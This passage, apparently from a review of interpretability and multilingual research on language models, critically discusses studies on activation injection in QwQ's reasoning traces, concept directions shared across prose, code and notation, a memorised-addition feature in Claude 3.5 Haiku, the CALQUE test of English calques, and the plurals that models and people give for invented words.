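QwQ's base model, which had no training in long reasoning, showed nearly the same changes when it read QwQ's traces. Language models therefore seem to adapt to a new use of a word whenever they read enough text that uses it that way. Training in reasoning mainly teaches QwQ to write that text itself.

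To test whether the adapted states help, the team took vectors from late in successful traces and injected them early in the traces of 100 other puzzles, wherever an action or relation was named:

new state = ⅔ × old state + ⅓ × injected vector, rescaled to the old length

They compared vectors from the same set of names, vectors averaged over all the sets, and random vectors. In the first ten layers, even random vectors raised accuracy, probably because they weakened the misleading meanings of the words. From layer 20 on, the averaged vectors helped most and the random ones least. The gains reached about 10 points for some sets of names but were smaller on average.

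The advantage of the averaged vectors is good evidence that they carry information about the action that doesn't depend on its name. How much QwQ relies on this information is less certain. It kept reasonable accuracy even when the team replaced the states for every action with the same vector, so it must also get a good deal of information from the surrounding text. Subtracting the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. All the traces were also about puzzles stated in English, so an obvious next step is to inject vectors from an English trace into a Swahili one.

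### Prose, code and mathematical notation

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a representation of reasoning that prose shares with code and mathematics. They chose 18 concepts, such as ordering things and drawing a conclusion from an if-then statement, and wrote three examples of each in six formats: English, French and Chinese prose, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They compared the hidden states at the last token in five models with up to 8 billion weights.

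Overall, the format influenced the states much more than the concept did. To isolate the concepts, Yuan and Su averaged each concept's states over all formats and kept the ten directions along which these averages differed most. They then replaced only a state's component along these directions with the corresponding component from another format, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

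| Part of the state replaced | Likeliest tokens unchanged |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
| Ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| Ten directions with the most overall variation | 60–74% |
| The whole state | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su regard the second row as evidence that formats share the concept directions and that the model uses them. But an exchange that had no effect would also score 100 percent, and exchanging random directions scored close to that. A better test would insert the directions for a different concept and check whether the predictions change to match. Removing the concept directions did change the predictions, but removing just five directions that encode the format changed them much more.

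The texts also limit what the experiment can show about reasoning. Each one included its conclusion, so the model had nothing left to infer by the last token. Some also revealed the concept they expressed, such as the Python version of the logical rule modus ponens, which was a function named "modus_ponens".

When Yuan and Su swapped whole states, English states preserved 65 to 73 percent of the most likely tokens in mathematical notation but only 16 to 22 percent in code. They propose that models separate formats that describe reasoning from those that carry it out as a procedure. This doesn't explain why English states preserved only 27 to 50 percent in Chinese, since Chinese prose describes reasoning too. The measure may partly reflect which characters usually come next in each format.

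Their classifiers provide better evidence. A classifier trained to recognise the concepts in one format identified them in another 33 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6 percent by chance. The formats therefore share some information about the concept. This agrees with Stolle and colleagues, who found similarities between everyday scenarios and their mathematical equivalents.

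### A memorised sum that works in any format

Even a computation that clearly works across formats may be very simple. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates the total and another works out its last digit. The second part includes a feature that becomes active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and this feature promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two parts give 95.

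The same feature was active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict an observation's end time from its start time and usual length. In an academic citation, it helped predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the 36th came out in 1995 (1959 + 36).

This feature depends far less on particular wording than a rule that multiplies whenever the word "thrice" appears. The model has to recognise that the situation calls for addition and find the right numbers, which may be far apart in the text or absent from it. But the feature itself is a lookup rule that links a pair of digits to a result without calculating it, like an entry in a memorised addition table.

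Lookup is a good method for adding two digits, because there are only 100 possible pairs, but it would be a poor one for planning, where the number of possible problems has no limit. A component can therefore serve every language and format and still contain only memorised cases or an unsound method. To find out whether it does, researchers have to vary the problem itself as well as its wording.

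### English constructions in other languages

The clearest evidence for language-specific patterns is in how models phrase things. The English sentence "I play the cello" is "Je joue du violoncelle" in French, literally "I play of the cello". *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALQUE, a test of whether models carry such English constructions into other languages. It has 5,583 pairs of sentences in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. The two sentences in each pair have the same meaning, but one uses the language's own construction and the other literally copies a construction from another language.

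A model's raw probabilities would favour short sentences and common words, so the team corrected for both:

score = (log probability of the sentence − log probability from word frequencies alone) / length

preference = score of the native sentence − score of the copied one

A negative preference means that the model assigns a higher probability to the copy, such as "Je joue le violoncelle", than to the native construction. Among the 39 models, the English-centric ones preferred native constructions more strongly in English than in the other languages. Models with more training in another language did better in that language, and model size made little difference.

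This could mean that the models know English best, so the team added a control in Japanese. It compared native Japanese sentences with copies of English constructions and with copies of German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese ones. The models had more trouble rejecting the English copies than the others, which general weakness in Japanese can't explain.

Two other things might explain the models' preference for English-like Japanese. The web contains a lot of Japanese translated from English, so the models may have seen the English-like versions there. The team also found its constructions by looking at mistakes that English speakers make when learning other languages, and prioritized types of mistake that one model often preferred to the correction. This could have selected cases in which models are especially likely to prefer the English-like version.

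Even a large bias toward English constructions would be weak evidence about how a model makes inferences. For example, Japanese speakers say that a fly is entering the eye, where English speakers say "I have a fly in my eye". A model that prefers the English construction in Japanese can still correctly conclude that the person should rinse the eye.

### Plurals of invented words

Forming words also depends on what a model has learned about each language. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. In the English version, they were told that a "sottle" appeared in the garden yesterday and another today, and had to say what there were now two of.

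The models did about as well as people overall, except for BERT, an older model that failed almost completely. Without BERT, accuracy was highest in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. This is close to the order by number of speakers, from about 1.5 billion for English to 8 million for Catalan, and further from the order by grammatical complexity, in which Greek comes last. Pantelidou and colleagues conclude that the amount of training text matters more than complexity.

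This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only four languages. The team didn't know how much training text each language had and assumed that the amount rises with the number of speakers. Models also did better in Spanish than in English, although English has about three times as many speakers. This may be because some of the English words resembled ones with irregular plurals. For example, "sungus" led both people and models to write "sungi".

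Still, we should expect some dependence on training text, because a model can't work out which ending Catalan uses through general reasoning alone. Some of the Catalan mistakes were also spelling mistakes. The plural of the invented word "fronja" should be "fronges", because Catalan changes "j" to "g" before "e". Both models and people wrote "fronjes", which has the right ending but the wrong consonant.
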